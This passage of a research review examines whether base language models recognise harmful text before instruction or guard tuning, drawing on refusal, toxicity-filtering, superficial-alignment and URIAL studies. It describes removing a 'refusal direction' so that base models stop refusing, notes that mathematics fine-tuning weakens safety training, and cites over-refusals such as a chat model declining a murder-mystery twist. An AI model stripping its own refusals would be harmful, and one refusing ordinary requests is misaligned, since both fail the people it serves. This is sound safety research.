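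s(toxic) = log P(word 1 | instruction) + log P(word 2 | instruction, word 1) + …

They repeat this with an instruction to write a text that contains no insults or slurs, which gives s(clean). The final score is

score = e^s(toxic) / (e^s(toxic) + e^s(clean))

Suppose a post has a log probability of −42 after the toxic instruction and −43 after the clean one. Its score is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, so it counts as toxic. Long posts always have low probabilities, but this doesn't matter much because the score compares two probabilities for the same post.

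In a variant, the prompt also included a few unlabelled posts from the same dataset to show the model what kind of text to expect. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts, and random guessing scores about 0.50.

| Method | Social Bias Inference Corpus | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
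| Yes/no question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative prompt | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative prompt with example posts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

These results are poor even though Wang and Chang picked the best prompt for each dataset. They concluded that language models don't understand offensive content very well without fine-tuning, and guessed that this is because developers keep such content out of the pretraining data. If so, even these results would support the idea that pretraining determines what a model can recognise.

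Both studies show that some ability to recognise toxic text appears before any instruction tuning. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the studies are older than Llama Guard, so they can't show that a modern base model would match a modern guard.

### The effect of question order

The order of a prompt, as well as its wording, can affect the score, even for an instruction-tuned model. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) asked two such models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, whether chatbot replies were harmful. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign replies from each model, then had both models judge them, using one prompt that put the question before the reply and another that put it after.

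| Judge and source of the replies | Order | Accuracy | Harmful replies caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 on its own replies | Question first | 77.0% | 96% | 42% |
| Llama 2 on its own replies | Reply first | 94.6% | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 on GPT-3.5's replies | Question first | 60.0% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 2 on GPT-3.5's replies | Reply first | 81.8% | 100% | 38% |

Putting the reply before the question raised Llama 2's accuracy on its own replies from 77% to 94.6% without any training. Almost all the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged even a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think that reading the question first primed the model to expect harm. GPT-3.5's accuracy on its own replies rose only from 98% to 99%, so the effect depends on the model.

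Llama 2's accuracy rose by 17.6 points without any change to the model, so the gain didn't come from learning more about harm. The model must already have been able to tell most of the harmful replies from the harmless ones. The sample was small and the team hand-picked explicitly harmful replies, so the result is weak evidence about subtler cases. It also doesn't show whether the ability came from pretraining or instruction tuning, since the two models had been through both.

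### Base models that refuse

Researchers can also test base models without asking them for a verdict. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They formatted each request as a user's message followed by the start of an assistant's turn, and counted the continuation as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

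On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. Instruction tuning nearly doubled the refusal rate for harmful requests, but the base models already refused them far more often than harmless ones.

In Qwen and Gemma, the refusals also seem to work the same way before and after instruction tuning. Kissane and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". When they removed this direction from the base models' activations, the refusals nearly disappeared. Adding it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%. A direction computed from the chat model also worked in the base model, so instruction tuning probably strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

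However, these may not be base models in the old sense. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the web has since filled up with chatbot output, including refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that pretraining for Qwen2, the next generation, included instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5's pretraining was similar, its base model may have learned to refuse by imitating assistants, much as it would in instruction tuning.

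LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data is older than ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. The three models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about 10% of those. But its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. When the researchers steered it with its own refusal direction, it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Removing the direction stopped Qwen and Gemma from refusing, but not LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is also a less capable model, which could explain some of this.

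In a later check, Pythia 12B, another base model with older training data, refused only 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by saying it was unable to help. The 100% is hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get the same score.

One commenter on the post offered the explanation that human assistants often decline harmful instructions, so a model playing an assistant should decline them too. Another added that a model playing a "henchman" would probably be less scrupulous. If so, refusal depends on the character as well as the request, and a base model that complies may still have recognised that the request was harmful.

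### Changing what a model reads

Benchmark scores can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. A better test is to change the pretraining data, keep all later training the same, and check whether the model's ability to detect harm changes. If it does, the difference must come from pretraining.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered pretraining data by toxicity as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of each document in C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they trained models on versions of C4 without the documents above a given score, and one model on a version without the least toxic documents. Before testing, they fine-tuned every model on the training examples of each toxicity dataset.

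| Version of C4 | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Light toxicity filter | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| Medium toxicity filter | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Heavy toxicity filter | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

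The heavy filter lowered scores by an average of 5.2% relative to the unfiltered version. Most of the loss was on DynaHate, whose items people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on DynaHate's round 4 fell by 8.6 points, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell by less than one point.

The heavy filter also removed 39% of the data, and training on less text might explain why the model did worse. But the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount, since detection improved by 1.8% on average when a separate filter for low-quality text removed 54% of C4.

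Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by as much as 1.9 points on the same dataset. Differences that small in the table could be noise, including the benefit of removing the least toxic documents. The 8.6-point drop is much too large to be noise.

Labelled examples did not make up for what the filtered model had missed in pretraining, which counts against the view that fine-tuning supplies most of the knowledge. But the filtered model still scored around 90 on two of the four datasets. It could have learned this much about offence from ordinary, mostly polite text or from the labelled examples, and the experiment can't separate the two because every model was fine-tuned.

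Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, removed this ambiguity by testing base models without fine-tuning. They trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds. To measure detection, they gave the models four worked examples in the prompt, asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic, and compared the answers with human ratings.

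Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose. General ability barely changed. In a comparison with equal amounts of training text, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. The models therefore seem to have learned something specific about toxicity from the 4chan posts. Linear probes on the models' internal states also support this.

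Li and colleagues explain this with a toy model. They treat each feature that a network has learned as a direction in its internal space, and define a feature's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so 0 means that a feature overlaps with no other and 1 means that the network can't distinguish it from at least one other. The toy network had to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped the most, and their entanglement fell sharply as the network was trained on more examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may store "toxic" in nearly the same place as some unrelated idea.

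Richer pretraining can also make later training more effective. Li and colleagues applied the same preference tuning to several versions of a model pretrained with different amounts of 4chan text, then scored the toxicity of their continuations of ToxiGen prompts from 0 to 100. The version with no 4chan text scored 38.9, and the version with 10% scored 27.5. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. These scores measure the toxicity of what the models write, not their ability to detect it, but the results fit the idea that later training draws on distinctions learned in pretraining.

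Their result doesn't quite fit the first premise, because 4chan contains plenty of abuse but probably little condemnation of it. A model may learn to treat toxic text as a distinct category just from being exposed to it, and learn that people disapprove of it from other parts of the data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the value of condemnation and explanation in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, gave them all instruction tuning that included safety data, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

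| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to give context | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With explanations of why things are harmful as well | 20.0% |

Removing all harmful text from the pretraining data made the models comply with harmful requests more often, while adding text that explained the harm made them comply less. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) extends this work and finds that the explanatory text helps most when it is added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

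This is only indirect evidence about moderation, since a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. The added text was also synthetic. A language model wrote the refusals and moral lessons, so they resemble instruction-tuning data more than web-crawled text.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining gave models a lasting ignorance of the subject, but that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text does not reliably prevent toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. This may be because specialist facts appear in relatively few documents, whereas evidence about what hurts people appears throughout novels, news, advice columns and arguments. If that's right, no realistic filter could remove that evidence, as one would expect if recognising harm is common sense.

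### Common sense or word association

All of this could be true even if pretraining taught models little more than which words tend to cause offence. Wang and Chang's results give some support to this possibility. On Civility, a plain list of offensive words scored 0.65, well ahead of every method that used GPT-2. They attribute this to the dataset's creators using keyword searches to collect it. On the other two datasets, GPT-2 with example posts beat the word list by 0.05 and 0.08, so it was using some information beyond the listed words, but not much.

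Their individual examples are also mixed. GPT-2 correctly passed a wrestling fan's swearing about a video and a joke about sitting on one's "ass" in an office chair. But it flagged a news item about a man charged with rape and murder and missed a slur-free racist joke about cotton in pill bottles, both of which most adults would judge correctly.

T5's performance is harder to explain by word association. The largest T5 was the best model in Schick and colleagues' test, even though its developers had removed from its training data every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. It can't have relied much on having seen those words in abusive contexts. But it was seven times the size of the largest GPT-2, and many of the texts it judged probably contained other obvious signals.

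A better test uses items whose wording doesn't match their intent. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) uses datasets selected partly for this reason, including one of explicit posts with no clear harmful intent and another of chatbot conversations in which the harm may be only implicit. ToxiGen is also useful because it was designed around implicit hate. The improvement Li and colleagues found on it is therefore hard to attribute to swear words alone, though a model could still have learned crude cues, such as which groups 4chan users often attack.

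Mendu and colleagues' web pages are the most direct test of whether a model does more than spot words, since toxic pages and pages that only discuss a harmful topic can share the same vocabulary. Two experts labelled 491 pages, and the researchers compared Perspective with GPT-4o, which had detailed guidelines and worked examples in its prompt. Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages with a precision of 0.80. GPT-4o caught 79% with a precision of 0.87, so it was doing more than spotting words. Its recall was 87% on sexual content but only 61% on pages promoting hate and violence, where its precision was 0.73. Mendu and colleagues attribute this weakness to news reports that repeat someone's hateful statement without endorsing it.

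Most newspaper readers make that distinction easily, but GPT-4o, a much more capable model than GPT-2, still had trouble with it in 2025. GPT-4o is also instruction-tuned, so even its partial success can't be credited to pretraining alone.

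## The case that instruction tuning mostly changes style

Most of the general-purpose models that match guards have been instruction-tuned, so it matters what that stage teaches them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that instruction tuning teaches style and hardly any knowledge. It says alignment (instruction tuning and preference tuning) teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text as a forum thread, an exam paper or a short story. If the hypothesis is right, tuning mostly narrows that range to one format, the helpful answer.

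If tuning teaches a model so little, a few examples should be enough. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing. The team wrote most of the rest in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

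Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The 43% includes ties, so the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases. The experiment also shows only that tuning can work with very little data, not that what the model learned was style.

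LIMA was weak on harmful requests, and only 13 of its training examples had a toxic or malicious prompt. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. It may have failed to detect the implicit malice, or detected it and answered anyway, as assistants often do with requests they label harmful.

### Comparing the models token by token

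Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the answers themselves. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, as follows:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model reads the question and the answer so far, then ranks every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.
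3. If the tuned model's token ranks first for the base model, the position is "unshifted". If it ranks second or third, the position is "marginal", and if it ranks any lower, "shifted".

Suppose a user asks for the smallest dog breed and the tuned model answers, "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." Counting each word or punctuation mark as one token, and with made-up ranks, the analysis might look like this:

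| Token | Thank | you | for | asking | ! | The | smallest | breed | is | the | Chihuahua | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank under the base model | 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the 12 positions are unshifted, three are marginal and one is shifted. The base model would be unlikely to open with thanks, but when given that opening, it names the same dog as the tuned model.

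In the real data, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in each of three pairs of base and tuned models. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", and words of apology and refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot". The models in each pair also differed more at the start of an answer than later. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to talk like an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) supports this by showing that a few stylistic words from a small tuned model were enough to steer a base model with 70 billion parameters towards the narrower range of continuations typical of tuned models.

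It's odd to count "cannot" as style in moderation, where the choice between opening with "Sure" and "I cannot" is the decision itself. The rest of the reply follows from that choice. The method also hides how much depends on it, because the base model always continues from the tuned model's words. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help", a base model can predict the next few words even if it can't recognize a harmful request.

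A small shifted share doesn't show that only style has changed, either, because training aimed at knowledge or reasoning also shifts few tokens. Continual pretraining trains a base model further on raw text to give it new knowledge. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same analysis to it and reports 75.6% of tokens unshifted and 5.6% shifted, much the same as for instruction tuning. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning for reasoning leaves 78.9% of tokens unshifted and shifts 5.5%, while reinforcement learning shifts only 0.2%.

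The whole benefit of training can also depend on a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. The team had the base model solve math competition problems, but substituted a trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to about 8%.

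In more than 90% of the places where the two models' predictions differed sharply, the trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three. This partly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly, but choosing the right token at the right point is a large part of being good at mathematics.

The token analysis is even less useful for a guard, whose verdict is a single token. Suppose a guard correctly labels a text "unsafe", while its base model ranks "safe" first and "unsafe" second. That position counts as marginal, although the base model got the answer wrong. A base model could misjudge every harmful item in a test this way without producing any shifted tokens.

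### An assistant without any training

Lin and colleagues also tried in-context alignment, which means getting a base model to act as an assistant through its prompt alone. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that can refuse to answer, then gives three example questions with answers. The first is about renewable energy, the second is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the third comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and offers constructive suggestions. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question.

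The test set has 800 ordinary prompts and 200 from collections of malicious requests and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 for safety.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
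| Llama 2 7B | Base, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | Base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | Base, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction-tuned version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base, no examples | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
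| Llama 2 70B | Base, URIAL with 1 example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | Chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

On average, the prompted base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored slightly higher than the official tuned versions. The safety scores, which matter more for moderation, rose the most. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. With one example, the question about renewable energy, it still reached 4.88. That prompt included a written instruction to avoid harm but no example of a refusal.

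The same prompt also made the model more helpful on ordinary questions, so it wasn't just refusing everything. The model must have been able to tell most of the malicious requests from the ordinary ones before any tuning. This is some of the best evidence that base models can recognise harm, but it mostly concerns easy cases. The test has no set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so it barely measures false alarms. Lin and colleagues do give one example of a false alarm, in which a tuned model, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

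### Where prompting falls short

The main reply is *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024). They used MT-Bench to test URIAL on more models. Each MT-Bench conversation has two turns, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned version |
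|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues used Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1 in their own study, and with those models, the prompted base model still won on the first turn. With the more capable models it was at least a point behind, and on the second turn it was far behind.

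Part of the second-turn gap comes from the format of the prompt's examples. URIAL's examples all have a single question and answer, so the prompt never shows the model how to handle a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. That closed almost half of the gap to the tuned version, which scored 7.73.

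They also found that much of URIAL's success came from how the model picked its words. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The prompt therefore contributed less than it had seemed to, because the base model could already follow instructions reasonably well without it.

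First-turn scores stopped improving after about 10 to 30 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning Mistral on the same examples gave nearly the same first-turn scores as prompting with up to 50 examples, and higher scores with more. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from prompting. Fine-tuned models were much better on the second turn, even though their training examples had only one turn.

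A prompt may fail to bring out something the model has learned, so a gap between prompting and tuning doesn't prove that tuning added knowledge. Still, a prompt clearly can't reproduce everything modern instruction tuning does, and some of what it misses could be skill. None of these experiments tested safety, where URIAL had made the biggest difference.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model turns text into hidden states, layer by layer. At the end, an output layer converts the final hidden state h into a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. Chen and colleagues froze everything except this last step and added a trainable correction ΔW:

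token scores = (W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match the chat model's as closely as possible. Because h still comes from the base model, the correction can only change how the model converts h into words, not how it processes the text. They defined superficial knowledge as the part of tuning that this correction can reproduce.

| Test | Model size | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat version |
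|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, accuracy | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the gain in truthfulness, and 58% of the gain in mathematics. The truthfulness share differed widely between the models, at 94% for the smaller one and 67% for the larger one.

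In one of their examples, the new output layer makes the base model set out its solution in an orderly way but doesn't fix its arithmetic. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The plain base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer, it works through the problem in the right order, as the chat model does, but gives the total as $894 instead of $694.

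Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples, which made them more harmful. The smaller model's harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, whereas with URIAL it fell to 1.29. So a small tuning set can teach a model to answer like an assistant without teaching it when to refuse.

The safety result suggests that base models already represent something about harm. An output layer can respond only to differences in the final hidden state, so if it makes a model refuse harmful requests but still answer mathematics problems, the hidden state must differ between the two. But the harm score is based only on harmful requests, so a model that refused any request containing a threatening word might score just as well.

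### Measuring how much information tuning adds

Chen and colleagues treat anything beyond the reach of the output layer as deep knowledge, but that is only one place to draw the line. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed another measure, which is how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task:

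C(T at score s, given the model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least s on task T using the model

The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

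Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many such programs and recorded the shortest one they found for each score. The base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4. The best instruction-following results took just over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. All of these programs are far smaller than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

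When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than programs built in other ways. The mathematics result from Chen and colleagues, in which a new output layer fell short, therefore isn't good evidence that the missing skill was absent from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues had raised an objection based on their finding that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this finding is consistent with the new definition, because a higher score may need a longer program.

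The developers' own tuning still achieved more than these programs did. On mathematics, the best score with the base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4%, which required a program of about 6 gigabytes. The tuned version reached 82.8%, and longer programs hardly improved on short ones. Some of the tuned version's advantage may come from practice on similar problems, since the developers had included the training data for this mathematics test in their tuning.

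We can't tell from a program's length whether it contains style or knowledge. Llama Guard's rule about linking to health resources, for example, fits in a sentence, so it adds very little to the length, but it can change the verdict on many replies about self-harm. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test moderation, but their measure could be applied to it by finding the shortest prompt that lets a base model match a guard model.

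### From chat tuning to guard tuning

All this evidence concerns tuning for chat, whereas guard training is tuning for classification. It makes sense to ask which parts of a long chat answer are knowledge and which are style, but a guard's one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", contains only the classification. Even if chat tuning changes only style, guard training could still teach a model what counts as harmful.

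The conclusion applies to guards only if, before guard training, the model already represents the guard labels' distinction between harmful and harmless text in a form it can use to reach a verdict. Guard training then only has to teach the model which word to output for each category and where to set the threshold. For any kind of harm where this isn't true, training also has to teach the distinction itself.

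It isn't enough to point out that tuning only reweights what the base model might have written anyway. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for tuning that maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a base model can't tell harmful texts from safe ones and gives "safe" and "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 each for every text. If the reward for the correct word is 3β higher than for the wrong one, the tuned model gives the correct word a probability of e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.95. Tuning has made the model a good guard by reweighting two words it could already produce, but its ability to recognise harm came entirely from the reward.

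An experiment in *Represented but misread* comes closer to guard training, although the task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text, not whether the text was harmful. Jochen Laubrock fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 chat conversations. In one version, he added 1,994 German-language news texts with correct labels. In another, he assigned the labels at random. The table gives d′, which measures how well the model's answers separate the two classes, regardless of where the threshold is set. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing, and a negative score means that its answers tend to reverse the two classes.

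| Texts to judge | Chat data only | With random labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct labels took a model from guessing to nearly perfect at telling human from AI news articles. Linear probes could already separate human from AI texts using the base model's hidden states, with a d′ of 3.14 on the newspaper articles. A probe trained on the base model's hidden states for the texts themselves also worked almost equally well after fine-tuning. The main change was at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For this task, the labels seem to have taught the model to use a distinction it already had.

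Training on a different question, about the topic of the news texts, had no such effect, so practice at giving one-word answers doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

The signs of AI writing differ between news and chat messages, and some point the opposite way. The fine-tuned model applied what it had learned about news to the chat messages and did worse than guessing. A guard trained on requests to chatbots could misjudge social media posts for the same reason, even if its base model represents the harm in those posts well. Poor results on a new kind of text therefore don't prove that a guard lacks knowledge.

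Instruction tuning can also change how a model reads the text. Laubrock tested models on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base version of OLMo 2 often judged these wrongly, although probes could recover the right answer from its hidden states, and supervised fine-tuning largely fixed the problem. Copying the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the statement into one of the base model's middle layers reproduced up to 82% of the improvement. In this case, tuning had changed how the model represented the statement as well as how it answered. The effect was smaller in three other models, at 19% to 45%.

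Tuning can also make models worse at some judgments. Across six model families, the tuned versions were on average worse than their base versions at telling human from AI texts when asked directly. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of two of the models and found thousands of true-or-false questions but no examples of judging authorship. This fits the idea that tuning improves the judgments that appear in its training examples, though a search of two datasets can't establish it.

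The premise is plausible for blatantly harmful requests. Llama 2 70B needed only a written instruction and one harmless example to respond safely to most of them, and a new output layer was enough to make the smaller Llama 2 models as safe as their chat versions. For borderline requests, none of these studies shows whether the base model's boundary between safe and unsafe matches the one in a guard's labels. And for rules that exist only in one company's policy, the premise can't be true of any model that hasn't seen the policy.

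## The case that fine-tuning adds knowledge or skill

Much of the evidence that tuning only changes style comes from tests in which people or GPT-4 rated chat answers. Better style raises such ratings, so those tests were most likely to detect a change of style. People who think tuning does more point to tasks with right and wrong answers, where scores keep rising long after the model has learned the format.

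Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made this case against LIMA. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on four kinds of task: grade-school mathematics, coding, following detailed instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require finding one fact and using it to find another. They increased the number of examples in steps, up to 10,000 where they had that many. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

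P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, which would take a model from 30% to 48%. Accuracy has to flatten out before 100%, but it was still rising over the range tested.

GPT-4o also sorted the mistakes Llama 3 models made before fine-tuning and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. In mathematics, though, the total number of mistakes correlated almost as strongly with formatting errors (r² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98), so the correlations are weaker evidence of added skill than the trends in each type of error.

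Their comparison with LIMA's own data shows that a preference test can clearly favour a model that gets most of its answers wrong. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time.

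This refutes the idea that a thousand well-written chat answers bring out everything a base model can do, but it doesn't show that the extra mathematical ability came from fine-tuning. The training solutions split each problem into smaller questions, and a base model may already be able to answer those once it has learned to split problems this way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 545-byte program for the same kind of problem suggests this, because 545 bytes can hold very little mathematics.

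### Facts from after the cutoff

A cleaner test uses facts that the base model can't have learned in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the date they give for the end of Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, and wrote two questions about each. The first was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The second required a further step of reasoning, such as identifying that artist's father.

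They tested the base model and a version they had fine-tuned on older multihop questions, which contained no news from after the cutoff. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model got the new facts | Base, direct | Base, multihop | Multihop-trained, direct | Multihop-trained, multihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Further pretraining on the events | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
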